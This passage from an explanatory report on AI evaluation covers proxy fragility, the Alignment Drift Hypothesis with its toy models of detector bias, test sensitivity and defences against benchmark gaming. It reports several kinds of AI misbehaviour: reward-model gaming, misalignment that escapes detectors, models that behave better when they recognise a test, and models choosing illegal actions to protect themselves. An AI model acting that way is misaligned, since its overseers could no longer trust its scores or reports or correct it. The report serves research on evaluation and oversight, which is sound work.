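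The result depends on attributes competing for resources. An assistant's calibration can improve without making its medical advice more dangerous, and a developer may be able to improve both. But a team that spends its whole budget on the attributes in an index has nothing left for the others.

The philosopher Neth objected that the model considers only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. A proxy could instead include every attribute in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and show that these simplified proxies can be catastrophic too.

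They also study proxies that are right almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the fourth, a crash, the highest value. Its values are right for 75% of outcomes, yet a powerful optimiser would choose the crash. This worst case shows that a proxy with a small error can be disastrous, but not how often training would produce such a proxy.

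Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard a system optimises. One design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the proxy regularly. In the table, the first half of the path helped because revenue and engagement were scarce, so a small gain in them outweighed the loss in the other two attributes. The designers should have stopped the system midway, when all four attributes were equal and the true value was as high as the resource limit allowed, but they could have known this only if someone was still monitoring the attributes that the proxy left out.

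### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Repeated selection on an imperfect test might also change a model's goals. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications when developers select for alignment at each step using fixed and unreliable metrics. Developers would correct the misalignment they can see but leave the rest in place. The modifications could be rounds of training or the growth of an agent's long-term memory.

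The argument uses an analogy from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random motion cools it unless a burner keeps supplying energy. Alignment may also be an unusual state, so random changes would mostly reduce it. Selection can counteract those changes, as the burner counteracts cooling, but it may stop working. For instance, when researchers train a language model against a fixed reward model, the language model eventually learns to produce words that raise its score without improving the answer, so researchers limit the number of training steps.

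The first of two toy models simulates a population of 10,000 agents. All start out aligned, but each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step, and each is either detectable or undetectable. After every step, developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned agents that take their traits from the current population.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 agents are undetectable, and 10% of all agents become misaligned in the first step. The developers replace the 95 misaligned agents they can detect and miss the other five. About 5% of the replacements are also undetectable, so the number of undetectable agents rises to roughly 55, five of them misaligned, and it keeps rising with every round.

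But selection also removes the agents that change quickly. In the simulation, the expected time before an agent became misaligned grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the share of agents still aligned fell only with the logarithm of that number. The speed depended heavily on the starting population. If few agents were stable at first, much more misalignment built up before the process slowed.

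The second toy model represents training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. The toy model has four parameters: capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measures alignment. If alignment is 80% and the detector's bias is 10 points, the reading is 90%. Training rewards capability and a high reading, and occasionally pushes alignment down slightly.

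Training raises the detector's reading both by making the model more aligned and by biasing the detector towards higher readings. Each correction therefore leaves the detector a little less accurate, and small pushes towards misalignment can accumulate undetected. If the detector is noisy, its bias grows even without those pushes, because false alarms also create pressure to make it report misalignment less often. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero.

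Clymer and colleagues also give a strong argument against their own hypothesis. Hidden misalignment is an unusual state too, so it isn't obvious why random changes should lead there. The hypothesis further assumes that hidden misalignment is possible in far more ways than alignment, that training can move from one to the other without losing performance, and that long training favours the larger group. As far as they know, nobody has tested these assumptions.

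The indirect evidence is mixed. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training, and that training against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in harmlessness or honesty, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on neutral instructions and found little change in how often it chose illegal actions to protect itself. In GPT-4o mini, such choices became more common and then less common again, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

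They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents but could hold for more powerful ones. Even if it is true, the change may be too slow to matter, and developers may improve their detectors faster than misalignment can get past them.

The second toy model supports a more modest conclusion that doesn't depend on the whole hypothesis. A developer that trains a model on an alignment score should expect the score to become less accurate, even if the model's values stay the same.

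### What a pass rate misses

A test can also miss failures. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches. If it raises no false alarms,

true failure rate = observed failure rate ÷ sensitivity

Suppose a model passes 97% of a safety test. If the test catches 60% of failures and has no false alarms, the true failure rate is 3% ÷ 0.60 = 5%. If it catches 99%, the rate is about 3%. False alarms lower the estimated failure rate. If the test catches 60% of failures but also wrongly fails 1% of good answers, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 3.4%.

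Now suppose the pass rate rises to 99% after an update. If sensitivity is still 60% and there are no false alarms, the true failure rate has fallen from 5% to 1.7%. But if the developer trained on the test, the model may fail just as often in ways that the test no longer catches. The pass rate would also be 99% if the failure rate stayed at 5% and sensitivity fell to 20%. We therefore can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the model is safer or the test is weaker. Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use, which lowers sensitivity further.

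Evaluators can estimate a test's sensitivity by planting known faults in a model, as software engineers do when they insert bugs into a program to see whether its tests find them. For a language model, an evaluator could fine-tune copies to flatter users in 5%, 20% or 50% of conversations, run the usual test on each copy, and record how much flattery it detects. Repeating this for other faults would show which ones the test detects well and how common each has to be for the test to detect it. Kaplan's models, trained on data with known shares of harmful content, are an example.

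Estimating a test's sensitivity requires many planted faults. If the test catches 60 out of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 69%. An observed failure rate of 3% then implies a true rate between 4.3% and 6.0%, even before allowing for error in the 3%.

Planted faults may be cruder than natural ones, which would make the test look more sensitive than it is. A tougher check is to train a model to pass the test while misbehaving in situations that the test doesn't include. If the training succeeds, passing the test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Evaluators should repeat whichever check they use when developers start using the test as a target, because the old sensitivity figure may no longer apply.

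### Defences against gaming

The easiest defence is for the evaluator to fix and publish the weights, pass mark, comparison pool, settings and number of runs before anyone sees the results, and then to report every run. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores, limit how many private variants each provider can test at once (perhaps to three), and list every model it removes. Wang and colleagues show that the choice of comparison pool can mislead even honest researchers. Two safety scores appeared to trade off against each other among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

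Fixed rules also give developers a fixed target, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that a proxy needs regular revision. To reconcile fixed rules with regular revision, an evaluator can announce revision dates in advance and score current models under both the old and the new rules. This makes it harder to time a change to suit one developer.

Held-out questions, which developers never see, protect against training on the test. Comparing scores on held-out and public questions can also reveal such training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 90% of 400 public questions right but only 78% of 400 equally difficult held-out ones. The gap of 12 percentage points is more than four times its standard error. Held-out questions leak over time, so the evaluator has to replace them and check that the new ones are equally hard.

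Adding new questions doesn't fix a weakness in how answers are judged. Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users every day, but a developer can still learn what its voters like, because their tastes change more slowly than their questions. An evaluator could have some answers scored by a second group of judges, either people or models, whose ratings developers haven't had access to.

Using outside evaluators removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can have others. The World Bank ranked countries that were also its shareholders. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which was developed outside the company. An evaluator is more credible if it discloses its funding, has written rules about who can see the questions, and can publish bad results without losing access to the next model. It should also test the version that customers get.

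Checks against real outcomes are the hardest to fake, because the insurer's costs from wrong answers don't depend on how the index is defined. But outcomes arrive late, and a harm that happens once in 100,000 conversations may not appear until thousands of customers have relied on the model. Outcomes can also become targets. For example, a provider whose payment depends on the number of complaints can lower that number by making it harder to complain.

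The evidence for these defences comes mostly from cases where they were missing, so their relative value is a matter of judgement. The insurer could sensibly start by having its lawyer check a random sample of real answers every month and keeping the results out of the provider's training data. If the index rises while the lawyer's error count stays the same, the insurer should suspect the index first.
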